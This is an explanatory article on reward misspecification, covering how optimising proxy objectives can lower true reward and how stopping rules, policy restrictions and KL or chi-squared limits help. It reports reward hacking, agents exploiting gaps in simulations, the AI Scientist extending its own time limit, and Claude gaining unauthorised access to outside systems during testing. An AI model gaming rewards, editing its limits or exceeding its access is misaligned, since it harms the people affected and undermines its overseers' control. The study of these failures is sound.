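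This holds only near the current allocation, so the optimiser must not move too far between updates. Suppose the four attributes start at 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 1.5. The first two have a sensitivity of 2 and the others about 0.67, so the designer includes the first two in the objective. If the optimiser moves 1 unit in total before the next update, all four attributes reach 1, which is the best allocation. If it moves 2 units, the attributes end at 1.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and true utility returns to its starting value. The distance moved is the optimiser's speed multiplied by the time between updates, so a faster optimiser needs more frequent supervision. The optimiser must also be unable to prevent the designer from changing the objective.

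Improvement is no longer guaranteed when the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive. Suppose four attributes have levels of 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 1.6, and the objective can include only two of them. If it includes the first two, the optimiser may take resources from the third, which is just as valuable as those two, instead of from the fourth.

Combining the two remedies solves this problem. At each update, the designer includes only the most and the least sensitive attributes and holds the others fixed. In the example, the first update equalises the first and fourth attributes at 1.2. The second and third updates each pair an attribute at 1.2 with one at 0.8 and bring both to 1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this procedure converges to the best feasible utility under their assumptions, which include those of both remedies.

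Neth points out that choosing which attributes to include requires measuring all of them and knowing how each affects true utility. If designers could do that, it is unclear why they would leave any out. One possible reason is that some attributes, such as the well-being of a community, are practical to measure occasionally but not constantly. The optimiser would then have to move slowly enough for occasional checks to be useful. Neth thinks a less demanding approach is more plausible, a form of early stopping in which designers halt the optimiser when things seem to be getting worse. Even this can fail if the harm appears late or if something other than the optimiser is causing the decline.

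Some experimental evidence supports updating the objective. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model serves as the stated objective, and developers can retrain it several times on new feedback. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) found that the harm from excessive optimisation tended to decrease over successive rounds, as the reward models came closer to the true preferences in the benchmark. But with some ways of choosing the starting model for each round, training often failed to recover from early damage, so correcting the objective doesn't necessarily undo what the optimiser has already done.

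### Including every attribute may not be enough

An objective can include every attribute people value but get their relative importance wrong. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, studied objectives that rise with every attribute but may be wrong about the trade-offs. An optimiser given such an objective always approaches the Pareto frontier, the set of states where raising one attribute means lowering another. They proved that some objective of this kind leads to a true utility of u or less, however the optimiser works, if and only if some point on the frontier has a true utility of u or less.

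One of their examples is an agent that runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. For some objectives that rise with both, the optimum is to serve as many meals as possible and give up satisfaction entirely.

In the four-attribute example, keeping the diminishing returns matters far more than getting the weights right. The worst points on the frontier have three attributes at the floor. An objective that adds up the four levels with weights of 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 leads to one of these points, because a linear objective is maximised at a corner. With a floor of 0.01, true utility there is −12.4, worse than the −7.8 from leaving two attributes out. If the objective instead keeps the logarithms but gives the first two attributes twice their correct weight, true utility is only −0.24.

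Cross and colleagues also considered objectives that are close to the true one in all but a small share of states. Suppose the possible states form a continuous, bounded space. However small the tolerance, and however small the share of states where the error may exceed it, some continuous objective meets both limits but has its peak at the worst possible state. The proof adds a narrow spike at that state. The earlier limit of 2ε on the loss doesn't apply, because it requires the error to be at most ε in every state.

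These results show only that such objectives exist. Cross and colleagues expect that, among objectives that pass a strict test, the most natural ones will be well aligned with what people value. To estimate the risk, they would need to know how likely training is to produce each objective that passes.

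## Reinforcement learning with a wrong reward function

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can. The stated objective is the reward function, which gives a number for each action in each situation and may differ from the true reward. With finitely many situations and actions, finding the best behavior is a linear program, so the earlier results about corners apply.

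### Policies as points in a flat-sided set

Suppose a delivery van is always at either a depot or a shop, and is equally likely to start at either. At each step it can stay or drive to the other place. Each trip to the shop has a reward of 1. Each trip back has a true reward of −0.4, but the designer's reward function gives it −0.6. The discount factor, γ, is 0.5, so each step counts half as much as the one before.

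The two places are the van's states. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and a deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state. The occupancy measure of a policy, η, records how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less:

η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ × P(the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t)

For the van, this is a list of four numbers, one each for staying at the depot, driving out, staying at the shop and driving back. They can't vary independently, because the van can only leave the shop if it started there or drove there earlier. For each state, the occupancies of its actions must add up to the chance of starting there plus γ times the total occupancy of the actions that lead there.

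These equations are linear, and the only other condition is that no occupancy is negative, so the possible occupancy measures form a set with flat sides. The set is bounded because the occupancies always add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 for the van. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that every point in the set is a weighted average of the points for deterministic policies, so each corner is the point for a deterministic policy. With |S| states and |A| actions, the set has |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, which is two for the van.

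A policy's total reward is the sum of R(s, a) × η(s, a) over all states and actions, where R is the reward function and η is the policy's occupancy. This sum is linear in η, so at least one best policy is at a corner of the set of possible occupancies.

| Policy | Trips out | Trips back | Stated reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never move | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Return to the depot and stay | 0 | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
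| Drive to the shop and stay | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always move | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The van should always move, but the stated reward is highest if it drives to the shop and stays there. The best corner changes when the stated cost of a return trip passes 0.5, the border between the two corners' normal cones. The mistake loses 0.1, which is within the earlier cap on selection loss. That cap is 0.2 here, an error of 0.2 per return trip times a change of one return trip.

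### Why true reward can rise and then fall

The table compares only the corners of the set, but an agent usually starts training inside it, with a more or less random policy. Karwowski and colleagues expect most training methods to roughly follow the path of steepest ascent, which always moves in the direction that raises stated reward fastest.

Inside the set, this is the direction of the stated reward, ignoring any part of that reward that can't affect the choice of policy. If it is less than 90° from the direction of the true reward, moving along it raises both rewards. At the boundary the path has to turn, as in the earlier disc example, and the new direction may be more than 90° from that of the true reward.

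The van's two rewards are only about 15° apart, but this is enough to cause a fall:

| Point in training | Trips out | Trips back | Stated reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Boundary | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| End | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At the boundary, the van never stays at the depot, so the only way left to raise the stated reward is to drive back from the shop less often. Each return trip avoided also removes half a trip out, which loses 0.5. Avoiding the return trip saves 0.6 under the stated reward, for a net gain of 0.1, but it really saves only 0.4, so the change lowers the true reward by 0.1.

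Karwowski and colleagues explain that true reward can start to fall at a boundary only if the angle between the true and stated rewards is larger than the angle between the stated reward and the perpendicular to the boundary. For the van, the second angle is about 7.5°. This angle gets smaller with each new boundary along a path of steepest ascent, so a fall becomes more likely as training continues.

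Their own example of this also has two states and two actions, but it uses a discount factor of 0.9 and randomly drawn rewards. They trained policies at 30 levels of optimisation pressure, from almost random behaviour to almost perfect pursuit of the stated reward. For one stated reward, true reward rose and then fell as the pressure increased. By the time it fell, the path had hit the edge of the four-cornered set and turned, and the best deterministic policy had switched from one corner to another.

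To see how common such falls are, they ran an experiment on small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and randomly generated environments. For each world, they drew a true reward and an unrelated reward at random, and mixed the two in different proportions to make ten stated rewards. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 resulting data points. Falls tended to be larger when the stated reward was further from the true one, and smaller when the agent gave little weight to the future. The number of states made no significant difference.

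The 19.3% doesn't estimate how often real projects go wrong, since designers' errors aren't random. It includes every fall in true reward, however small, but leaves out cases in which true reward levels off far below its best value without falling.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an experiment in which the stated reward for a legal reasoning language model favoured surface features such as citations and legal jargon. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, stated reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 while true reward stayed near zero. The correlation between the two rewards was also close to zero, as we would expect if they were almost at right angles.

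### Stopping before the fall

If the trouble starts at a boundary, one remedy is to stop training there. Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for this that doesn't require knowing the true reward, only a limit, θ, on how far its direction could be from that of the stated reward. Training should stop as soon as:

gain in stated reward ÷ distance moved < sin(θ) × length of the stated reward

Distance here means distance within the set of occupancy measures. If the next step makes an angle φ with the stated reward, the left-hand side is cos(φ) times the length of the stated reward. Some possible true reward lies at an angle of φ + θ from the step, and the step would lower that reward if the angle were more than 90°, which is equivalent to cos(φ) < sin(θ).

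When θ is a valid limit, no step the rule allows can lower true reward. If each step also gains less stated reward per unit of distance than the one before, as in steepest ascent, then of all the policies on the path, the rule picks the one with the highest worst-case true reward. Karwowski and colleagues applied the rule to the worlds from their main experiment, and it prevented every fall in true reward.

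For the van, a limit of 15° stops training at the boundary, where the true reward is 0.55, before the reward falls to 0.50. A limit of 5° would be too low to stop training from reaching the wrong corner. But if the designer had been right about the return trips, a limit of 15° would have stopped training at a reward of 0.45 when 0.50 was available.

In the experiments, stopping early gave up between 10% and 44% of true reward on average, depending on the type of environment. The average loss was about 10% in the randomly generated environments, but the median there was only 0.1%, so a minority of runs accounted for most of the loss. In a grid with a cliff that the agent had to avoid, both the average and the median were over 40%. Karwowski and colleagues conclude that the method is most useful when it is essential to avoid a fall in true reward.

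The limit on the angle is also hard to obtain. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from how the designers learned the reward, or from occasional expensive measurements of true reward, such as expert judgement. Designers could also use these measurements to correct the stated reward whenever the rule requires stopping, and then resume training. Karwowski and colleagues proved that this procedure would reach the true optimum if the corrections kept improving, but they did not test it at scale.

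Later work replaces the angle with a correlation, which is easier to estimate. In 2025, Laidlaw and colleagues proposed measuring how well the stated and true rewards correlate on the states and actions that a trusted reference policy visits, and penalising the agent for moving its occupancy measure away from that policy's. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead trained agents to do as well as possible under the worst true reward that has the given correlation, r. They proved that:

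gain in true reward ≥ r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

Here g is the gain in stated reward over the reference policy, and χ² measures how far the occupancy measure has moved. Each reward is measured in units of its standard deviation under the reference policy. With r = 0.8 and g = 1, true reward must rise by at least 0.8 if χ² is 1. The guaranteed gain is 0.2 if χ² is 2, and true reward could fall by 0.4 if χ² is 5. The geometry is the same as in the stopping rule, with r as the cosine of the angle between the rewards.

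In tests on five environments, the new method had better worst-case results than the penalty. But the guarantee covers only policies that never do anything the reference policy wouldn't. Elsewhere the correlation provides no information, and true reward could be arbitrarily low. (The next section covers limits of this kind for language models.)

### Giving the agent fewer policies to choose from

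Designers can also restrict what the agent can do. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave a theoretical reason why this might be necessary. They call a pair of rewards "hackable" if the rewards rank two policies in opposite orders, so that switching from one to the other would raise the stated reward and lower the true reward.

If the agent can choose any policy, including random ones, every stated reward is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or treats them all as equal. This is because both rewards are linear, so when they point in different directions, some small change in policy raises one and lowers the other. Considering only policies that are close to the best, or only those that are almost deterministic, doesn't help, because these sets still allow such a change.

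When the set of policies is finite, however, there is always some stated reward that ranks the policies differently from the true reward but is still safe, because it gives some of them equal value and never reverses the order of any pair. If the van can use only the four deterministic policies, any stated return cost between 0 and 0.5 ranks them correctly. At exactly 0.5, the two best policies tie, which is safe in this sense. If random policies are also allowed, any error in the cost reverses the order of some pair.

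A particular stated reward can still be hackable when the set of policies is finite. The van's designer chose a cost of 0.6, which is hackable even with four policies. Skalse and colleagues also accept that their definition may be too strict, since two policies that the rewards rank differently do no harm if training never moves from one to the other. Still, they conclude that preventing reward hacking in practice requires limiting either the set of policies or the optimisation, unless designers stop relying on reward maximisation.

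In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested what happens when agents have more options. They wrote nine wrong reward functions for four simulated tasks: controlling self-driving cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing an Atari game. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each reward function, since larger networks can represent more policies. True reward fell as the networks grew with five of the nine reward functions, and in four of those cases the agent's behaviour changed abruptly at a certain size.

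One of the abrupt changes happened where a side road joins a highway. The true objective included short journey times, but the stated reward used average speed instead. Smaller networks let the self-driving car merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly, while larger ones stopped it on the side road. Stopping the car raised the average speed because most of the cars were already on the highway, but it also raised the average journey time because the stopped car never reached its destination.

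They also varied the action set directly in the traffic task, keeping the network size fixed, by rounding the agent's chosen acceleration to the nearest multiple of some number. If accelerations run from −1 to 1, rounding to multiples of 0.5 leaves five possible actions. Rounding to multiples of 0.1 leaves 21, including the original five. The finer resolution therefore cannot lower the best attainable stated reward, but it may raise or lower the true reward of the policy the agent learns.

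In the test, making the actions finer left the stated reward roughly unchanged but lowered the true reward. The agent apparently found policies that did about as well on the stated reward but worse on the true one. In terms of the quadratic model, the stated reward was nearly flat between the better and worse policies, so it did little to keep the agent from moving to the worse ones.

This is suggestive, but it is a single test on one task with one size of network. Rounding also affects how an agent explores and learns, so the test can't establish that true reward stayed higher because the agent had fewer actions to choose from. Rounding doesn't prevent large mistakes in general either, because it hardly changes the range of actions, and a car with only five accelerations to choose from can still stop on the side road.

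More recent theory supports the general idea. Marklund and colleagues argue that a flawed objective can be useful if the agent's capabilities are suitably limited. They proved that such an objective exists no matter how little information it is allowed to contain about the true one, provided that some of the policies an uninformed agent might choose are better than others. A designer would still have to find the right limit on capabilities.

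### Why learned controllers use extreme actions

Rounding removes the actions in between and keeps the extremes, which trained agents often choose. Engineers call a controller that switches between its extremes a bang-bang controller. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) studied why agents with a continuous range of actions so often behave this way.

Suppose a motor can apply any force a from −1 to 1, and that each unit of force changes the system's motion in proportion. At any given moment, the effect of the force on future reward is then ka, where k depends on the state of the system. If using the motor costs nothing, the best force is 1 or −1, depending on the sign of k, as with the completely flat public programmes earlier. Adding a cost changes the answer:

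| Value of a unit of force, k | Best force with no cost | Best force with cost \|a\| | Best force with cost a² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A cost proportional to the size of the force adds a third option, applying no force. Only the squared cost adds curvature, which makes intermediate forces worthwhile.

The effect of an error in the reward also depends on the action cost. If k is actually −0.1 but the stated reward sets it to 0.1, an agent with no action cost chooses the opposite extreme from the correct one. With a cost of |a|, it does nothing in either case, and with a cost of a², it chooses 0.05 instead of −0.05.

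Seyde and colleagues tested how much agents rely on extreme actions by restricting four standard learning algorithms to the largest and smallest value of each action. On a set of simulated robot tasks, the restricted agents generally did about as well as ordinary ones. Ordinary agents also tended to end up using extreme values, particularly on tasks such as walking and running. One task, which had a penalty on actions, required a cart to swing a pole upright and balance it. Ordinary agents used extreme forces to swing the pole up and forces near zero to keep it there.

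Extreme actions may be optimal for the reward the designers wrote, but many of these benchmark rewards leave out energy use and wear, which matter for a real robot. A designer can add a penalty on actions to account for them, although Seyde and colleagues found that such penalties can also discourage the exploration an agent needs to learn.

If the cost isn't part of the true objective, adding it also loses some reward. In the first row of the table, a designer who adds a squared cost to make movement smoother gets a force of 0.25, which earns a reward of 0.125. A force of 1 would have earned 0.5.

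### When the limits do not hold

The caps on loss can also fail when the feasible set is larger than the designers intended. In a simulation, the feasible set is whatever the program allows. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases in which AI systems surprised the researchers who built them. In several, the reward was a reasonable measure of success but the limits on the agent had gaps. Designers often leave such limits unstated because people would respect them anyway, but an AI agent "is bound only by what is actually implemented".

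Researchers trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek with movable walls, boxes and ramps. The playing area had no edges at first, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers added boundary walls and a penalty for leaving the area. Both teams then learned to exploit flaws in the simulated physics. The hiders pushed ramps through the new walls and out of the seekers' reach, and the seekers rode on top of boxes to get into the hiders' shelters.

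Another group trained agents to fight battles in the computer game StarCraft II. The agents learned to leave the area where they controlled their units. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought well, so the agents earned their reward without learning to fight. The researchers saw the reward rising and thought training was working until they watched the battles.

An agent can sometimes edit the limit meant to constrain it, and then the limit does not bound its actions. The AI Scientist, a system that uses language models to carry out research projects, had two hours for each experiment. When one experiment ran out of time, the system edited its own code to extend the limit to four hours instead of making the experiment faster.

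These anecdotes don't show how common such failures are. But the cap ‖e‖D depends on the real diameter of the feasible set, which was infinite in the first version of hide-and-seek. Fixing one gap at a time has the same weakness as Dantzig's limits on bouillon and bran, because each fix blocks only the behaviour that prompted it.

The same problem has occurred outside simulations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its language model, Claude, reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the test environment had been left connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and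 security efforts* adds that models also made use of misconfigured limits in the company's internal tests, but did not compromise any outside systems in doing so.

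## Keeping a language model close to its starting point

A language model can write almost any text, so developers can't list in advance which answers it is allowed to give. Instead, they often limit how far training can move the model from where it started.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the stated reward is the score of a reward model, which predicts which answers people prefer. The language model learns to give answers that score highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes some models that learn to write long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful, and others that learn to repeat rare tokens (fragments of words) that happen to raise the score.

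The usual limit compares the model with a reference model, which is often a copy saved before this stage of training. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the reference model gives answer y to a prompt, and π(y) the probability that the trained model gives it. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is:

KL = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The KL divergence is zero when the trained and reference models are identical, and it grows as the trained model favours answers that the reference model rarely gives. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. Best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest score, gives a sense of scale. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that under mild conditions the divergence of best-of-n sampling from the reference model is at most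 log n − (n − 1)/n. This bound is 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

### How the limit changes the answers

The average reward is linear in the probabilities, so without a limit the best policy is at a corner, where the model always gives the highest-scoring answer. Now suppose that the divergence can be at most κ. With a multiplier β on this constraint, the first-order condition is that r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every answer, where r(y) is the stated reward. Rearranging gives:

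π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The trained model is therefore the reference model with each answer's probability reweighted by exp(r/β), and β is the reward gained from one more nat of budget. Replacing the budget with a penalty of β per nat gives the same solution. The table shows an example with three answers.

| | Stated reward | Reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | No limit |
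|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0 | 60% | 28% | 7% | 0% |
| Answer B | 1 | 30% | 38% | 27% | 0% |
| Answer C | 2 | 10% | 34% | 66% | 100% |
| Average reward | | 0.5 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 2 |
| Divergence (nats) | | 0 | 0.30 | 1.06 | 2.30 |

An answer that the reference model never gives keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) works out the case where the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The odds of passing then rise by a factor of e^(1/β), and no answer can become more than e^(1/β) times as likely. With β = 0.5, a pass rate of 1% rises to about 7%. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and the same pass rate rises to more than 99%.

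### How far the average error can shift

Let e(y) be the stated reward of an answer minus its true reward. Training changes the average of this error, and:

gain in true reward = gain in stated reward − shift in average error

If no error exceeds B in absolute value, the shift is at most B times the sum of the absolute changes in probability (a dual-norm cap like those described earlier). Pinsker's inequality limits that sum to √(2κ), so the shift is at most B√(2κ). The shift can never exceed 2B, so the Pinsker cap is useful only when the budget κ is below 2 nats.

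A better cap is available if large errors are rare, in the sense that the error e is sub-Gaussian with scale σ. Roughly, this means its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. More precisely, log E₀[exp(t(e − μ))] is at most ½t²σ² for every t, where E₀ is the average over the reference model's answers and μ is the average error under that model.

To derive the cap, compare the trained model with the reference model reweighted by exp(te). The divergence between these two can't be negative, and writing it out gives:

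t × shift ≤ κ + log E₀[exp(t(e − μ))] ≤ κ + ½t²σ²

Dividing by t and choosing t = √(2κ)/σ, which makes the right-hand side smallest, gives:

shift ≤ σ√(2κ)

The average error can reach this cap if errors are normally distributed. A budget of 2 nats lets it rise by up to 2σ, and a budget of 8 nats by up to 4σ. By the same argument, the average error can fall by at most σ√(2κ), so the selection loss relative to the best model within the budget is at most 2σ√(2κ).

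The actual loss may be much smaller. Suppose true rewards and errors are independent and normal under the reference model, with standard deviations γ and ε. Training on the stated reward then raises true reward by √(2κ) × γ²/√(γ² + ε²), while training on a perfect reward would raise it by √(2κ) × γ. The share lost is 1 − γ/√(γ² + ε²), the same as for the planner with 1,000 flat programmes. This share does not depend on the budget, so a larger budget always raises true reward.

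### One rare, overrated answer

An error has a heavy upper tail if the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. A KL budget then gives no cap. Suppose the reward model overrates one answer by x and scores every other answer correctly, and the reference model gives the overrated answer with probability 1/x³. Each row of the table is a separate case.

| Answer overrated by | Probability under the reference model | Probability after training | Divergence (nats) | Average error after training |
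|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻¹² | 1% | 0.22 | 100 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1% | 0.034 | 1,000 |
| 10⁸ | 10⁻²⁴ | 0.01% | 0.0045 | 10,000 |

The average error rises from row to row while the divergence falls towards zero. In the last row, the stated reward has risen by about 10,000, although the model still answers as it did before 99.99% of the time. If the probability of the overrated answer fell exponentially instead, as e⁻ˣ, each unit of average error would require about one nat of divergence.

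In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if the stated reward is heavy-tailed, then for any target, however high, and any positive KL budget, however small, some policy within the budget has an average stated reward above the target. If the true reward is light-tailed, such a policy may be hardly any better than the reference model. They also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the true reward rises without limit as the penalty weakens.

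The theorem on heavy tails does not show that training will find such a policy, but Kwa and colleagues think that holding KL at a fixed value would probably not prevent the failure. They imagine a model that can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it gives overrated answers, and how overrated those are. It can raise the stated reward at the same KL by giving more extreme answers and offsetting the extra divergence with lower quality in its ordinary answers.

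They then tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores looked roughly normally distributed on 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Its scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens were harder to classify but still consistent with light tails. A search for high-scoring sequences found none that would raise average reward enough to justify the KL divergence required. A model that gave the best one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the chat model, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. The search could not cover every sequence, and light-tailed rewards suggest but do not prove that the errors are also light-tailed.

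Even when errors are bounded, a KL limit may still let a bad answer become common. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that a KL limit guarantees a low probability of reward hacking only when both the limit and the reference model's probability of hacking are small. If the reference model hacks the reward in one of every million answers, a limit of 0.01 nats lets that rate rise to about 0.2%, a limit of 1 nat to about 10%, and a limit of 10 nats to about 76%.

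### The rise and fall of true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure carefully how true reward changes with KL. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgements of pairs of answers. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the large one.

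True reward rose at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the results well:

- best-of-n sampling: d(a − bd)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model, and b was smaller for larger reward models. With best-of-n sampling, true reward peaks at d = a/(2b). The gain over the starting model disappears when the KL reaches four times its value at the peak, or about 7.4 times with reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to about 10 nats.

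Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so a KL limit that suits one method may not suit the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. For a given KL divergence from the starting model, the penalty raised the stated reward but made no measurable difference to the true reward. It affected the true reward much like stopping training early. They warned that this result might be sensitive to the training settings.

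Independent normal errors can't explain the fall in true reward, because they would let it keep rising. Since the reward models Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to be light-tailed, they suspect that errors depend on true quality. They describe a reward model that is exactly right about very good and very bad answers but makes normally distributed errors about middling ones. If true reward has a standard deviation of 1, and the errors have a standard deviation of 2 for answers within 1 of the average, then stronger optimisation fills the highest scores with more and more middling answers that have large errors. The average true reward therefore approaches 1 and can go no higher. Gao and colleagues attribute the actual fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep favouring length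 after extra length stops helping.

More preference data should allow a larger budget. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on how much larger. If training uses M comparisons and a share p of all possible answers is relevant to a given prompt, the gain in true reward is at most:

σ√(2 min(κ, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread of true rewards. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If pM rises from 10,000 to a million, the largest useful budget rises from about 9.9 to 14.5 nats, and the cap on the gain rises by only 21%. The proof pessimistically assumes that knowing the reward of one answer doesn't help predict the reward of another. Even so, the predicted pattern explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in tests in which a 70-billion-parameter model stood in for people.

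### Limiting chi-squared divergence instead

KL depends on the logarithm of how much more likely an answer has become, so a huge increase in a tiny probability costs little. Chi-squared divergence depends on the square of the change:

χ² = E₀[(π(y)/π₀(y) − 1)²]

The shift in average error equals E₀[(π(y)/π₀(y) − 1)(e(y) − μ)]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

shift ≤ (standard deviation of the error under the reference model) × √χ²

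This cap requires only that the error has a finite variance. In the first row of the earlier table, the overrated answer produces a KL of 0.22 nats but a χ² of about 10⁸. The error has a standard deviation of 0.01, so limiting χ² to 1 would limit the shift to 0.01 instead of 100.

When tails are light, the KL cap is tighter than the χ² cap. Mroueh shows that best-of-n sampling has a χ² divergence of at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). For n = 1,000 and normal errors, this bound gives a cap of about 22 standard deviations, compared with 3.4 from KL.

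In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) used this reasoning to set the correlation-based penalty mentioned earlier. They subtracted a multiple of √χ² from the stated reward. If the stated and true rewards have a correlation of 0.8, the multiple is 0.6 times the standard deviation of the stated reward. They compared penalties on the agent's actions in each state with penalties on its occupancy measure (how often it takes each action in each state). The table gives the median true reward over five runs at the best strength they found for each penalty.

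| Task | Reference policy | No limit | KL on actions | KL on occupancy | χ² on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic rules | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

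Without a limit, every agent ended up far worse than its reference policy. Limits on actions prevented this but brought almost no improvement in the pandemic and insulin tasks. In the insulin task, giving slightly less insulin at each step changes each action only a little, but over time it takes the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. A limit on occupancy restricts that drift directly.

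The limits also prevented some improvement, and the amount varied a lot between tasks. In the insulin task, agents trained on the true reward scored −43.4, only a little better than the best limited agent. In the pandemic task, they scored −2.65, and the limits prevented most of the possible improvement.

For a chatbot that gives a single answer, limits on actions and on occupancy are the same, so only the choice between KL and χ² matters. The difference of 0.13 in the last row is smaller than the standard deviation across the KL runs, which was 0.27. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the choice between limiting actions and limiting occupancy to matter also for language models that act over many turns or use tools.

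### Limiting each part of a composite reward

Some developers add up several rewards, such as one for helpfulness and one for safety. Each reward may stop being a good guide at a different point. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) looked for these points and used them as limits.

The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the model's reply matched the wording of a real reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. In place of human ratings, they used an average of other text-quality measures. When the model maximised either reward alone, its rating rose and then fell. Because the rewards were correlated, the pair of reward levels that gave the highest rating differed from the levels at which the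 rating peaked when each reward was maximised alone.

The most successful method required each reward to equal its best level and, subject to that, kept KL as low as possible. The solution is again the reference model reweighted by an exponential, exp(μ₁r₁ + μ₂r₂), but now each reward has its own multiplier, which training adjusts. With an ordinary KL budget, the developer has to fix the relative weights in advance. The more obvious method, maximising the weighted sum while capping each reward at its best level, did worse than two other constrained methods, probably because training became unstable.

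Setting the target levels 10% too high or too low gave worse results. Finding the right levels required either several training runs or repeated checks against the true measure during one run. The experiment covered only one small model and two rewards, so it does not show how well the method works with many components.

### Does current training still use a limit?

Many developers now train models on tasks with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics problems. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the standard algorithm for this training, which DeepSeek used for its R1 reasoning model, includes a KL penalty. But Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues report in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the penalty, while the Kimi team kept it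 for stability. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) follows other recent work in setting the penalty's weight, β, to zero.

The case for dropping the penalty depends partly on how accurate the reward is. If a program checks the final answer, there is less error to guard against, but a KL limit still restricts rare correct solutions as much as equally rare ways of exploiting the reward. If the reference model solves a problem once in a million attempts, a limit of 1 nat on that problem keeps the trained model's success rate to about 10%. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) argues that the penalty caps performance because it discourages reasoning outside the reference model's usual range.

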